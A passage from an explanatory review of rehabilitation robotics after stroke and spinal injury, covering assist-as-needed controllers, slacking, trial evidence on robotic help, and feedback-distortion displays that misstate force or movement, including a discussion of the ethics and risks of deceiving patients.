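In a game that counts only hits and misses, the robot can use a simpler rule. FINGER, for example, raises its help after each miss and lowers it by a quarter as much after each hit.

Each miss adds *x* to the help and each hit removes *x*/4, so if the patient hits a proportion *p* of the notes, the average change in help per note is (1 − *p*)*x* − *px*/4. This is zero when *p* = 0.8. A patient who hits more than 80% of the notes gets less help, which makes the next notes harder, while one who hits fewer gets more. Taheri and colleagues give the general rule that if a miss adds α times as much help as a hit removes, the success rate settles at α/(α + 1), which is 50% when α is 1, 75% when it is 3 and 80% when it is 4.

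Researchers tried the rule on 16 stroke survivors, aiming for them to hit 50%, 75% or 99% of the notes in the game, and the patients averaged 48%, 74% and 98%. The rule worked less well for four healthy volunteers, who hit 72% of the notes when the target was 50%, because the robot could stop helping but couldn't make the game any harder.

To measure effort, Taheri and colleagues had the robot block the fingers on about 15% of the notes, chosen at random, and record how hard the patient pushed. Patients pushed less hard at higher success rates, so a robot designed only to get the most effort would aim for less than 80%. The 80% target gives up some effort to keep patients motivated. Besides the higher motivation ratings in the earlier FINGER trial, Farrens and colleagues cite a study of home training in which success rates of 80% to 90% predicted the best perseverance.

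The rule controls success rather than effort, so patients can slack. Someone who eases off will miss more notes, receive more help and soon return to 80% success. Farrens and colleagues limited this by adjusting the help only in the first session of each week, then holding it constant for the rest of the week. In those later sessions, easing off would lead to more misses but no extra help.

FINGER gives no help until the patient pushes with 2 newtons of force, so a completely passive patient gets none. Pneu-WREX would still carry that patient's arm to the target. Wolbrecht and colleagues object that many triggers of this kind split a movement into a part the patient drives and a part the robot drives, when the two should work together throughout. A fixed threshold also excludes anyone too weak to reach it, however hard they try.

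### Telling "cannot" from "is not trying"

A patient may miss a note because they are exhausted or because they are distracted, and the rules described so far would respond the same way in both cases. Several recent controllers are designed to distinguish between the two.

Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*, argue that error-driven controllers hide a loss of effort. When the patient eases off, the robot pushes harder, so the error stays small and the controller doesn't record the change. Their alternative measures how hard the patient pushes along the intended path, then separately sets how strongly the robot helps and how much the patient's own push affects the movement.

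Kim and colleagues gave three controllers the same artificial input, in which the patient's push had dropped to 45%. Their controller estimated the human contribution at 0.28, compared with 0.60 for an error-driven controller and 0.54 for one with a forgetting factor. They count the lower figure as a success because the simulated patient was doing less. The test shows that the controller can detect slacking, but it doesn't show that the controller prevents it, because the artificial input could not increase in response, as a real patient's push might.

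Measuring how hard a person pushes doesn't explain why they start pushing less. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*. When an arm leaves its expected path, the person may be too weak to follow it or may be aiming somewhere else. Their controller treats sustained pushing against the robot as evidence of a different aim, and active muscles that produce less force than expected as evidence of weakness. It then divides its adjustments between the path and the amount of help.

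Nine healthy volunteers reached for targets at three heights, with or without weights on their wrists. The controller had no information about the target height. Its average tracking error was 0.017 radians, or about 1 degree, compared with 0.127 radians for an ordinary error-driven controller. Part of that advantage comes from Li and colleagues measuring error as the distance between the arm and the controller's own path, which the new controller could move towards the arm. When lifting weights tired the volunteers, the estimates of their strength fell and the help rose, but neither change was statistically significant.

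This controller estimates where people want to go, not whether they are trying. Leng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Flow-Theoretic Multimodal Control Framework Fusing Mental and Physical Engagement*, address effort more directly by combining muscle signals with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their robot responds to four combinations:

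- If the person seems focused but the muscles are weak, it helps.
- If the person seems focused and the muscles are active, it gives little help.
- If the muscles are active but attention seems to have drifted, it withholds help and stiffens its guidance, which the paper calls a "haptic penalty".
- If both signals are low, it loosens its guidance and moves towards pausing the session.

In a comparison with a controller that used only muscle signals, ten healthy volunteers tracked a target about equally well while the average assisting force fell from 1.85 to 0.51 newtons. The share of time they were classed as both focused and active rose from 4.6% to 42.8%. However, the force figure excludes the pull of the robot's guidance, and stiffer guidance can also assist the movement. The "penalty" was also inconsistent. In one volunteer's session, the guidance was slightly stiffer during focused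 work than during distraction, while in another's it stiffened sharply when attention drifted.

This work is not yet ready for clinical use. In a separate test of the four responses, the volunteers acted out the states on cue, for example by concentrating while keeping their muscles slack. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that intention and movement are naturally linked in healthy people but may not be after a stroke.

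Li and colleagues point out that a controller gives unnecessary help when it mistakes a change of aim for weakness. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may move the path to wherever the arm has sagged and withhold support the patient needs. With the EEG controller, a weak patient who is concentrating hard might still produce signals that look unfocused, and the robot would then respond as if the patient had given up. If the controller misread a stronger patient in the same way, the robot would stiffen against someone who was doing what the therapist had asked.

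Too much help may waste some practice, and the excess is easy to miss because the movement looks good. Too little help causes failures that the patient can feel and, during walking, could cause a fall. Designers who can't be sure why a patient is struggling therefore have some reason to help first and reduce it later.

A therapist can also decide where the robot should help. In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2025) link the patient's robot arm to a second one, which reproduces the patient's movement for a therapist. The therapist pushes only where the movement needs correcting, and the system changes that part of the path while leaving the rest as the patient prefers. This method requires a therapist's time, which robots are partly meant to save.

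### What patients notice and what they are told

Patients can feel a robot push, but they may not notice it pushing slightly less each time. In the worked example, the robot's help never drops by more than about 0.15 newtons from one repetition to the next, roughly the weight of three sheets of office paper. But a patient pushing towards a note will probably notice when FINGER blocks the finger altogether.

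Patients' injuries also affect what they can perceive. Farrens and colleagues report that over half of people with long-standing strokes have impaired hand proprioception, the sense of where the hand is and how it is moving. When a divider also hides the hand, some of them may have little idea how much of a movement was their own.

Wolbrecht and colleagues report that patients "felt in control" during training, and attribute this to the robot's softness, which let the arm stray from the planned path. But a patient can feel in control without knowing how much the robot is lifting, and the paper doesn't report asking patients to estimate this.

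The published instructions are mostly about the task. Emken and colleagues told people to walk as consistently as possible without looking directly at their feet. Wolbrecht and colleagues told patients when to relax and when to follow the cursor, and Taheri and colleagues explained how to play the game. None of the three papers mentions telling participants that the help would fade or, in the FINGER study, that the robot would sometimes block their fingers. All participants gave informed consent, and the consent forms or staff may have explained more than the papers report.

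It would be useful to know whether telling patients that the help will fade changes how hard they work. If slacking is purely automatic, telling them may make little difference. But Kim and colleagues describe slacking as something patients learn after repeatedly seeing the robot finish the task, and Balasubramanian's link between too much help and boredom suggests another possible cause. On either account, patients who knew that the help would fade might try harder from the start. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same fading help and explaining it to only one.

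## What trials show about giving or withholding help

Engineers who design robots to withhold help expect patients to recover better if they do more of the work themselves. In October 2026, Ritwika Choudhuri and colleagues published *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, a meta-analysis of nine randomised trials with 272 stroke survivors. Their aim was to separate the effect of a robot's help from that of the rest of the therapy. In each trial, both groups did much the same exercises for the same length of time, and the main difference was whether the robot helped, how much, or in what way.

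Patients in the "assisted" groups gained more on the Fugl-Meyer score, with a standardised effect of 0.425 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.858). A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' average gains divided by the standard deviation of those gains. In a trial with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, 0.425 would be about 1.1 points on the 66-point scale. The confidence interval ranges from no benefit to a large one. Choudhuri and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low because the trials were small, mostly lacked double-blinding and had inconsistent results. Two trials had effects above 1.6, while the other seven ranged from −0.33 to 0.76.

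### What the pooled figure leaves out

Even a precise result wouldn't have settled whether robots should withhold help, because Choudhuri and colleagues excluded trials in which one group probably had to try harder than the other. This made sense for their question, since they wanted to isolate the effect of physical help, but engineers withhold help to make patients try harder. They excluded two trials that compared active patients with passive ones, three that compared help with resistance, and two that deliberately enlarged patients' errors. One of the excluded trials is the wrist study that Reinkensmeyer cites as a poor result for robotic therapy.

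The "assisted" label also covers different kinds of treatment. In one trial, the "assisted" group had assist-as-needed control and the comparison group had constant guidance, so a good result for the group that presumably got less help raises the pooled estimate of the effect of help. In two others, a robot moved the hand in both groups, but it responded to brain signals of intended or imagined movement in only one. In the smaller of these trials, which trained 30 severely impaired patients for four weeks, patients whose robot responded to their brain signals gained 3.4 points on a shortened Fugl-Meyer scale, against 0.35 for the rest. The larger trial, with 74 patients, found no significant difference.

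The remaining six trials compared more physical help with less or none. The table gives the average Fugl-Meyer gains that Choudhuri and colleagues extracted from them.

| Comparison | Patients | Gain with more help | Gain with less or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and wrist robot that helped in every session, or in half of them | 13 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| FINGER with high help, or low help | 30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
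| FINGER with physical help, or virtual assistance | 30 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Arm robot with forces fitted to each patient's deficits, or no force | 19 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hand exoskeleton with help, or without | 19 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Arm exoskeleton with motors, or with mechanical weight support only | 19 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Pooling only these six trials by the same method gives a standardised effect of about 0.15, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.55. This calculation is rough, the trials were selected after their results were known, and six small trials can't rule out a moderate benefit from help or a small harm. Still, most of the apparent benefit in the full pool seems to come from trials that tested something other than the amount of help.

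### Equal effort, different amounts of help

*Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model* (Rowe, Chan and colleagues, 2017) compared high and low levels of help from the FINGER robot. Thirty people with long-standing strokes and moderate impairment played the music game for three hours a week over three weeks, making about 8,000 movements each. One group got enough help to hit 82% of the targets, and the other got enough to hit 55%. The protocol controlled the number of movements, their size and the effort patients put into them.

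The main measure was the Box and Blocks Test, which counts how many small blocks a person can move over a partition in a minute. A month after training, both groups had improved, with no difference between them. Rowe and colleagues report that high help raised Fugl-Meyer scores and pinch strength, particularly in people with more severe finger impairments. Choudhuri and colleagues describe these effects only as trends, which seems safer because the groups' Fugl-Meyer gains immediately after training differed by only half a point, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

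This trial is useful because it held effort constant. If the interference described by the guidance hypothesis were large, the low-help group should have recovered better, but it didn't. With fifteen people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that withholding help is worthwhile mainly when it gets patients to do more than they otherwise would.

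It also shows that a robot can give plenty of help without letting effort drop. Help may also be useful in itself. On a Hebbian account of learning, connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together, so a patient who tries to bend a finger and feels it bend may strengthen the link between command and sensation. Rowe and colleagues found that patients with a poor sense of finger position benefited less from the training, as this account predicts. Balasubramanian includes a similar sensory route in his causal model of robotic therapy, but marks it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

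Patients in the high-help group were more motivated, but everyone made the same number of movements, so the extra motivation could not lead to extra practice, as it might at home. Reinkensmeyer believes that the practice needed for more than a modest improvement in the hand is "all but impossible" to provide in current care, and he values physical help partly because success keeps people practising. A robot that gets patients to put a little more effort into each movement could therefore do harm overall if they stop using it.

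### Fading help against constant help

The best evidence for assist-as-needed control comes from *Robot-assisted reach training with an active assistant protocol* (Cho and Song, 2019). The trial randomly assigned 38 people with long-standing strokes to assist-as-needed control or constant guidance, 19 in each group. Everyone practised reaching in six directions for 40 minutes, three times a week for six weeks. The assist-as-needed group gained 4.0 points on the Fugl-Meyer score, compared with 2.0 in the guidance group. It also improved more on the Action Research Arm Test, in which patients grasp, grip and pinch objects and make larger arm movements.

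Cho and Song's assessors didn't know which training a patient had received, which makes the result more credible. But the patients were only mildly impaired, and both the 2-point advantage and the 4-point gain are below the 5.25-point threshold for clinical importance.

It is also unclear why the assist-as-needed group did better. If its patients tried harder, the trial supports the usual case for withholding help, though the trial arguably should have failed Choudhuri and colleagues' rule against unequal effort. If they didn't try harder, something else about the help must explain the advantage. Measuring how hard each group pushed would have helped to separate these explanations.

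A smaller trial in the same review had a similar result without any motor assistance. Over eight weeks, seven stroke survivors practised reaching while a robot gradually reduced its support for the weight of the arm, and seven others kept full support. The area patients could reach grew more in the first group. Patients can presumably feel their arm getting heavier, so this kind of withdrawal is fairly open.

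People with spinal cord injuries did not show the same advantage. Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, compared an assist-as-needed controller with one that the patient triggered by pushing past a set force. The triggered controller did not adjust continuously, but a therapist changed its force threshold and time limit between sessions. Patients trained the elbow and wrist in ten 90-minute sessions.

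Neither group improved significantly on the Action Research Arm Test, and the groups' results did not differ. Movement quality, which the robot measured with its motors off, improved in both groups, but more with assist-as-needed control. Frullo and colleagues had planned to enrol 24 people so that 20 would finish, but they enrolled 17 and 14 finished. Those 14 had lived with their injuries for 16 years on average. A trial this small could have missed a real difference, and ten sessions may be too few to change an arm after so long. The comparison group also had to push before the robot would move, so the trial compared two ways of demanding effort and did not test effort against passive movement.

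### Walking robots

Robotic help failed most clearly in walking training. *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat* (Hidler, Nichols and colleagues, 2009) compared training by therapists with training on an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that straps onto the legs and moves them through a stepping pattern on a treadmill. The patients were in the first months after a stroke. After eight weeks, those who trained with therapists walked about 0.25 metres per second faster than before, and those who trained with the robot walked about 0.12 metres per second faster.

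Slacking could explain the gap, since this version did nothing to prevent it. Emken and colleagues mention a related hypothesis from research on spinal cord injury, that rigid help puts the nervous system into a state of "learned helplessness" in which it relies on the trainer to do the work. Other differences could also explain the gap. For example, a therapist can vary the walking task and respond to a patient's balance, and the early Lokomat restricted how the body moved. The trial also scores only 5 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, with no credit for blinding, for concealing group assignments in advance or for analysing patients in their original groups.

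Reinkensmeyer counted two poor results for robots, but there is at least one other. George Hornby and colleagues studied 48 stroke patients who could already walk. Each patient had 12 half-hour sessions with either a therapist or a robotic orthosis. According to HealthDay's *Training with therapist improves walking after stroke*, the therapist group improved more in speed and in how long they could support themselves on one leg while walking.

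Patients who can't walk seem to fare differently. *Repetitive locomotor training and physiotherapy improve walking* describes a German trial that combined physiotherapy with practice on a motorised gait trainer. At the end of treatment, 41 of 77 patients in that group could walk independently, compared with 17 of 78 who had physiotherapy alone. Six months later the figures were 54 and 28. Giovanni Morone and colleagues studied 48 patients who could not walk and divided them by the severity of their leg weakness. HealthDay's *Long-Term Gait Benefits With Post-Stroke Robotic Therapy* reports that adding robotic training to conventional therapy gave better results in the more severely impaired patients when they left hospital and two years later.

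These trials used different machines and comparisons, so they can't establish a general rule about when a robot should help. Help may be most useful to people who couldn't otherwise practise the movement at all, because a robot that waits for a step gives no extra practice to someone who can't take one. People who can already walk slowly may lose practice when a robot does the stepping.

### When preventing slacking slows learning

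A robot can also discourage slacking in a way that makes learning worse. Sans-Muntadas, Duarte and Reinkensmeyer (2014), in *Robot-assisted motor training*, asked 21 unimpaired people to learn a target movement by reinforcement, with larger rewards for movements closer to the target. They also wrote an algorithm that scored people against their own best performance rather than a fixed standard, so that weaker performers could earn rewards as large as anyone else's.

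Everyone learned the first movement quickly, with or without this adjustment. But raising the rewards artificially made people explore less and learn more slowly, especially after the researchers changed the target. Adding an "anti-slacking watchdog" slowed learning further.

The effect of the rewards is easy to understand, since someone already scoring well has little reason to try a different movement. The watchdog's effect is more surprising. It may have discouraged poor attempts, including those people made to find out what would work, since a robot can't easily tell a lazy movement from an experimental one by its score.

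This result may matter for stroke patients. Reinkensmeyer hypothesises that their recovery depends on a trial-and-error search. If so, they need to vary their attempts and learn which ones worked, and a robot that demands steady high effort could interfere with that search. But the result comes from healthy people learning an arbitrary movement in a laboratory, which is very different from months of therapy for patients, so it should not be the only basis for choosing a clinical robot's settings.

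### Effort, motivation and lasting recovery

The strongest evidence is about effort within a session and comes from experiments such as those with Pneu-WREX. The evidence that patients keep working over a whole course of treatment is weaker. Grosmaire and Duret (2017) reviewed the records of 16 people who had 16 sessions of assist-as-needed arm training in the first months after a stroke. Within sessions, the robot's help held steady and performance did not decline. From one session to the next, help fell and performance improved.

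The steady help within sessions suggests that these patients weren't slacking. The fall in help between sessions is weaker evidence of the robot's effect, because people often improve on their own in the months after a stroke, these patients were also receiving usual care, and there was no comparison group.

More help seems to motivate people better, at least those with moderate, long-standing hand impairment. But low help did not demoralise the patients in Rowe and colleagues' trial. Both groups had better depression scores a month after training and more confidence in what their hand could do. Patients can apparently cope with missing nearly half the notes for three weeks, but it is unclear whether they would put up with it for months with nobody expecting them at the clinic.

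The evidence on lasting recovery is much thinner. Reinkensmeyer wrote in 2026 that rehabilitation robotics "must prevent slacking", because he regards engagement and effort as preconditions for recovery through practice. The trials support a more moderate claim, that patients who stay passive or let a machine carry them through a movement they could make themselves probably lose some benefit. This doesn't mean that the robot giving the least help is best, and for severely impaired patients it may well be the worst.

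A therapist can also prevent slacking without withholding help, for example by asking the patient to push before the robot helps, using an accurate warning tone or setting a harder task. Cho and Song's result gives some reason to prefer adaptive help over constant help, mainly for mildly impaired people who had a stroke long ago, but no reason to hide the adaptation from them.

Some patients may gain little no matter how much the robot helps. Reinkensmeyer reports that people with poor finger proprioception did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training. His group has begun to train proprioception itself, using games in which the robot moves the player's hand to convey information that would normally appear on the screen.

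## Displays that misstate force, movement or success

The robots described so far change how much physical help a patient gets. Designers can instead use feedback distortion, which means showing the patient a force, movement or score that differs from the one measured. For example, if the screen shows less force than a patient is exerting, the patient may push harder to reach the usual figure.

The clearest case is the work on robotic finger training that Bambi Brewer, Roberta Klatzky and Yoky Matsuoka of Carnegie Mellon University published between 2002 and 2007. They didn't want patients to notice that the display was distorted, because those who did might dismiss it as unreliable.

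### Limits that patients set for themselves

Brewer (2006), in *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, starts from the idea that some patients attempt less than they can do, possibly because of habit, self-doubt or fear of failure. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, long periods of little improvement can also discourage people from trying to exceed their usual level. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2003), in *Feedback Distortion to Overcome Learned Nonuse*, presented a feedback distortion system as a remedy for learned nonuse, a habit that constraint-induced therapy uses a mitt to treat.

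When people repeat a movement, they tend to aim for the level they have just reached, so their last attempt largely predicts the next. The method exploits this tendency by displaying the same push as weaker than before. People then push harder until the display looks as it did earlier, exceeding their previous performance while believing they have only matched it.

There is some evidence that patients hold back. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), in *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation*, assessed three patients at the start of every session, and all three then did better than the assessment predicted. Fear or habit may not have been the reason, since stiff fingers could have loosened with practice. But the results suggest that a therapist who sets the day's difficulty from an opening assessment will often set it too low.

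### What people fail to notice

To keep a distortion hidden, designers need to know the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person reliably detects. Researchers often measure it by asking people which of two stimuli is larger. In each trial of a wrist experiment reported in *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning during gamified rehabilitation exercises* (2025), a robot turned the participant's wrist twice, once by 15 degrees, and the participant said which turn was larger. The two turns became more alike after a correct answer and less alike after a wrong one, so over 30 trials the difference between them approached the smallest the participant could feel.

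*Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) measured the hand's thresholds for force and for distance moved. The table compares these thresholds with the extra force that people produced when the display gradually showed less for the same effort. The extra-force figures for young adults come from the Robotics Institute, and those for the other groups come from *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004).

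| Participants | Force threshold | Distance threshold | Extra force under distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 35 | 19.7% | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| Adults over 60 | 31.0% | 16.1% | 72.5% |
| One person with a traumatic brain injury | 46.0% | 45.0% | 97.7% |

Brewer and colleagues based the size of the distortion on the thresholds, so people with duller perception got a larger distortion. The last column therefore doesn't show that older and injured people respond more strongly to a false display. Relative to their own thresholds, the older adults and the injured person responded about equally, with increases of 2.3 and 2.1 times the threshold. The injured person is also a single case, and brain injuries affect sensation in very different ways.

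The forces were small. Brewer and colleagues give each threshold as a percentage and in newtons, which implies starting forces of about 1.5 newtons for the young adults and 2 newtons for everyone else. For comparison, FINGER starts to help only after the user pushes with a force of 2 newtons.

These thresholds describe how well people tell one force from another. People seem to find it harder to notice that a display doesn't match their movement. In *The Tolerance for Visual Feedback Distortions in a Virtual Environment*, Matsuoka, Allin and Klatzky (2002) found that people could not reliably detect an inaccurate display until the distortion reached 36%. They hoped such distortion would help even stroke patients with perceptual or cognitive deficits, who are also the least able to discover that the display is wrong.

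The display also affected how participants rated their own effort. Brewer and colleagues found that the force shown on the screen accounted for 99% of the variance in these ratings, even when it was false. Perhaps people felt the effort that the screen implied. They may also have based their ratings on the screen because it was easier to read than the sensation in their fingers. Either way, a therapist could have learned little from the ratings about how much force these people were producing.

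### How the target rises

Suppose a patient is used to pushing until the screen shows 10 newtons. If the designers make the display show 30% less than the true force, the patient has to produce 10 ÷ 0.7, or 14.3 newtons, to see 10 again. If they later reduce the displayed value by another 30%, the patient has to produce 14.3 ÷ 0.7, or 20.4 newtons.

| Steps of distortion | Share of true force displayed | True force needed to show 10 N |
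|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0 N |
| 1 | 70% | 14.3 N |
| 2 | 49% | 20.4 N |
| 3 | 34% | 29.2 N |

Each step multiplies the true force, so it doubles after two steps and nearly triples after three, while the number on the screen stays the same.

If a display understates force by 30%, the user must apply 43% more force to reach the same reading. The older adults in the experiments could usually detect an increase of 31%, so users might notice a single jump from 10 to 14.3 newtons. To keep the increase at 31%, the display could understate force by no more than about 24%. Even this assumes that the threshold stays the same percentage at 10 newtons, five times the force at which Brewer and colleagues seem to have measured it.

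Designers can avoid jumps by changing the scale a little at a time. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), in *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment*, found that gradual distortion within one experiment changed people's movements by significantly more than the just-noticeable difference. They mixed in some trials without visual feedback, in which people had to reproduce the target by feel. These movements changed too, so the distortion had altered people's sense of what the target felt like, not just how they steered a bar on the screen. The change occurred even when the researchers had told people beforehand that the display might be distorted.

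### Three patients and no control group

In the therapy test, three people with long-standing strokes or traumatic brain injuries each trained for six weeks, and all three had better hand function afterwards. The Robotics Institute describes a patient with a traumatic brain injury who did not detect distortion of up to 92%, and whose range of motion and maximum force increased significantly. Presumably the patient had to do 92% more to produce the same picture on the display. If the display had instead understated the true value by 92%, the patient would have had to do more than twelve times as much.

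The test had no control group practising for six weeks with an accurate display, so the exercise alone might explain the gains. Some of the feedback was also truthful. Brewer and colleagues used either distortion or "progression", which Brewer defines as truthful feedback that emphasises and encourages gradual improvement. A display could do this by marking the patient's best push so far and drawing a line slightly above it. The three patients were willing to follow both kinds, but they were too few to show whether one worked better.

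That comparison is important to the case for deception. If patients will work towards an honest target that rises a little each day, designers have no need to hide the rise. Distortion would work better only for patients who would refuse to try for 14 newtons if they knew the true figure. Such patients may well exist, since fear of failure was one of Brewer's reasons for developing the method. But distortion also hides improvement that might have given them more confidence, so someone who doubles their strength over six weeks may go home believing that it never changed. The therapist could reveal the true figures at the end, though that would also reveal the deception.

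Brewer called for more work before the technique spread to clinical practice. Some followed, but most of it measured only immediate effects. Supple and Brewer (2011), in *Preliminary investigation into the effects of visual feedback distortion*, tested ten people an average of 11 years after a stroke. A robotic device measured how far they could move the elbow and wrist while the researchers introduced distortion in increments below the just-noticeable difference of two degrees. Distortion had a narrowly significant effect on range of motion at the elbow and a similar effect at the wrist that was not significant. Getting a patient to reach a few degrees further during a test is useful for assessment but does not show recovery.

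Other researchers have tried distorted displays with walking, and *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait* cites Brewer's finger training as a reason for doing so. In *Walking Speed Influences the Effects of Implicit Visual Feedback Distortion*, people watched two bars that represented the lengths of their left and right steps. While the bars were distorted, the walkers changed the symmetry of their steps without being told to, and larger distortions had larger effects.

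The best-known example of benevolent deception in rehabilitation is a display that secretly under-reports the user's performance. There is good evidence that people don't notice the under-reporting and that they push harder with it. But no controlled trial appears to have compared a course of therapy using such a display with the same course using an accurate one, so there is almost no evidence that people recover better.

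### Pain, fatigue and overexertion

A finger pressing with 2 or 4 newtons is unlikely to be harmed much. The risk would be greater with a shoulder, an inflamed tendon or a patient with a weak heart. In a later paper, Matsuoka's group describes people in the earlier experiments as producing more force without feeling that they were making more effort. This makes the method attractive and the session pleasant, but it also creates the risk, because people rely partly on the feeling of effort to know when to rest.

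In the worked example, a patient producing 20.4 newtons may report the effort that goes with 10. The muscles still tire according to the force they produce. The display probably affects pain less than it affects perceived effort, but the false figure could lead a patient to misinterpret the pain. Someone whose thumb begins to ache at what looks like the usual 10 newtons might conclude that their condition is getting worse, or might keep pushing because they think such a light force can't do any damage.

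Patients may also reach their real limit without knowing it. If a patient's maximum is 18 newtons, the second step of distortion puts the target out of reach. The screen will show no more than 8.8 newtons however hard they try, even though they managed 10 last week. A method meant for people who fear failure would then have made them fail and misled them about why.

Common safeguards rely on what patients report. For example, in a recent trial of a different kind of distortion, researchers gave people extra rest as needed so that they reported little or no fatigue. This is sensible when the reports are reliable, but a display that changes perceived effort makes them less reliable. A robot that under-reports force would need a hard limit on the true force, and the therapist would need to see the true force throughout.

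This limit is hard to set because the method is meant to get patients past the most they can do in an opening assessment, so that figure can't serve as the limit. A therapist would have to judge from the condition of the joints and muscles how much more is safe, then raise the limit slowly enough to see how the hand responds the next day.

### Displays that flatter

A display can also be wrong in the patient's favour, and virtual assistance sometimes does this by enlarging the movement on the screen. In the finger-training study by Farrens and colleagues, the software magnified movements on either side of the midpoint between each patient's fullest bend and fullest extension, so a small bend could carry the cursor all the way to the string. The software also allowed looser timing. In the Pong-like game, it instead enlarged the paddle and slowed the ball, changes that patients could see.

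Farrens and colleagues randomly assigned 46 stroke survivors to three groups. Fifteen had physical help, 16 had virtual assistance, and 15 played a version in which the robot conveyed part of the game by moving their fingers. The virtual assistance group was equally successful but less motivated, because its members felt less competent and enjoyed the games less. All three groups gave similar ratings for how useful the training was and how much effort they put in.

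Farrens and colleagues conclude that physical help makes people feel competent because the finger goes where they meant it to go. This is plausible, and it limits what a display can do. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, what people saw almost completely determined how hard they thought they had worked. In Farrens's experiment, people saw themselves succeed about as often as the other group but still felt that they weren't doing well. They may have felt how little their fingers were moving, noticed that the game had become suspiciously easy, or missed the pleasant sensation of a hand that works.

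The paper describes brief training on the games beforehand but doesn't mention telling patients that the screen would enlarge their movements. Patients couldn't see their hands to compare their real movements with the display. Even so, the study is weak evidence of deception. The designers needed patients to hit notes, whether or not they believed their fingers had moved as far as the screen showed, and the low ratings for competence suggest that many didn't believe it.

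*Tailored robotic training improves hand function and proprioceptive processing in stroke survivors* (Farrens, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports results from nine two-hour sessions over three weeks. Among patients with a poor sense of finger position, those who had virtual assistance could move 4.5 more blocks in a minute than before, compared with 0.8 more for those who had physical help. Virtual assistance, the less motivating treatment, thus seems to have worked better for these patients, although the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.068) and the subgroups were probably small. Patients whose robot conveyed the game through finger movements gained the most, at 7 blocks.

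However, the Fugl-Meyer impairment scores in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* show gains that favour physical help for the groups as a whole. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns a subgroup's speed with blocks and the other concerns everyone's impairment. But neither gives a clear reason to prefer one treatment for all patients.

The result with blocks also doesn't show that flattery helped. Farrens and colleagues suggested instead that patients who move without a robot's help have to rely on the sensations from their own movements. If this is right, the benefit came from removing the robot's help, and the enlarged picture merely kept the game playable. Reinkensmeyer similarly suggests that people with poor finger sensation respond badly to robotic training because, without an accurate signal of what each command did, the brain searches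 inefficiently for commands that work. These patients depend more on the screen for that signal, so they are probably the easiest to mislead with a false display and may be harmed most by it.

### Amplified movements and learning

Other games enlarge movements more freely. *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning* describes several, including Duck Duck Punch, which extends stroke patients' reach so they can hit targets, and a game in which people with Parkinson's disease smash balloons. One study found that Duck Duck Punch combined with aerobic exercise improved arm function after a stroke. The exercise may have contributed to that result, so the study is only weak evidence that enlarging movements helps.

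Belén Ballester, Paul Verschure and colleagues have used a game that amplifies the weak arm's movements to get patients to choose that arm more often. A patient who can reach with either arm will usually pick the one that succeeds, so the weak arm gets less practice and becomes an even worse choice. Amplification makes the weak arm succeed more often, which gives the patient a reason to use it again.

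The Carnegie Mellon group used the opposite distortion to address the same problem, learned nonuse. Which distortion makes more sense depends on why the patient avoids the movement. A display that understates performance might help someone who can do more than they attempt, but it would make matters worse for someone who keeps trying and failing.

Amplification could also interfere with learning. If the same turn of the wrist produces different results depending on how much the software corrects it, the patient can't easily learn what their own movement did. The 2025 wrist experiment tested this concern with 24 healthy adults, who steered a virtual plane through gates by turning the wrist. For half, the software constantly pulled the plane towards the ideal path. For the other half, it corrected the plane's path only when the plane strayed too far, which the researchers expected to be better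 for learning.

Neither group showed the improvement the researchers were looking for, either in how finely people could sense the position of the wrist or in how accurately they could reproduce an angle. The study had no group that played without assistance, and the researchers acknowledge that including one would have been wise. Without it, nobody can tell whether the assistance prevented learning or the game was a poor way to teach the skill. The study also had fewer than the 128 people the researchers calculated they would need to detect a moderate difference between the groups.

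### Fabricated input in brain-computer games

Some patients can't move their hand at all, so there is no movement to enlarge. A brain-computer interface can let them play a game by imagining a movement, which the computer tries to recognise from their brain signals. Recognition often fails, so a patient who has concentrated hard sees nothing happen. Bastian Hougaard and colleagues have studied a way to reduce this frustration that they call fabricated input, in which the game occasionally acts as if it had recognised a command when it hadn't.

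Fabricating a success goes further than amplification, which starts with something the patient did. The patient may believe that their brain signal moved the character on the screen when the software was set to move it regardless. This false belief matters for practice because the patient is trying to find out which mental effort works.

It is unclear how much harm this does. The two brain-signal trials in the 2026 meta-analysis gave mixed results, and the larger one found no significant difference even though the exoskeleton moved at random for the comparison group. A game that fabricates one success in ten would preserve far more of the link than random movement, so the loss might be slight. But designers could reduce frustration honestly, for example by having a companion character visibly help the player after a few failures.

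### Exaggerated errors

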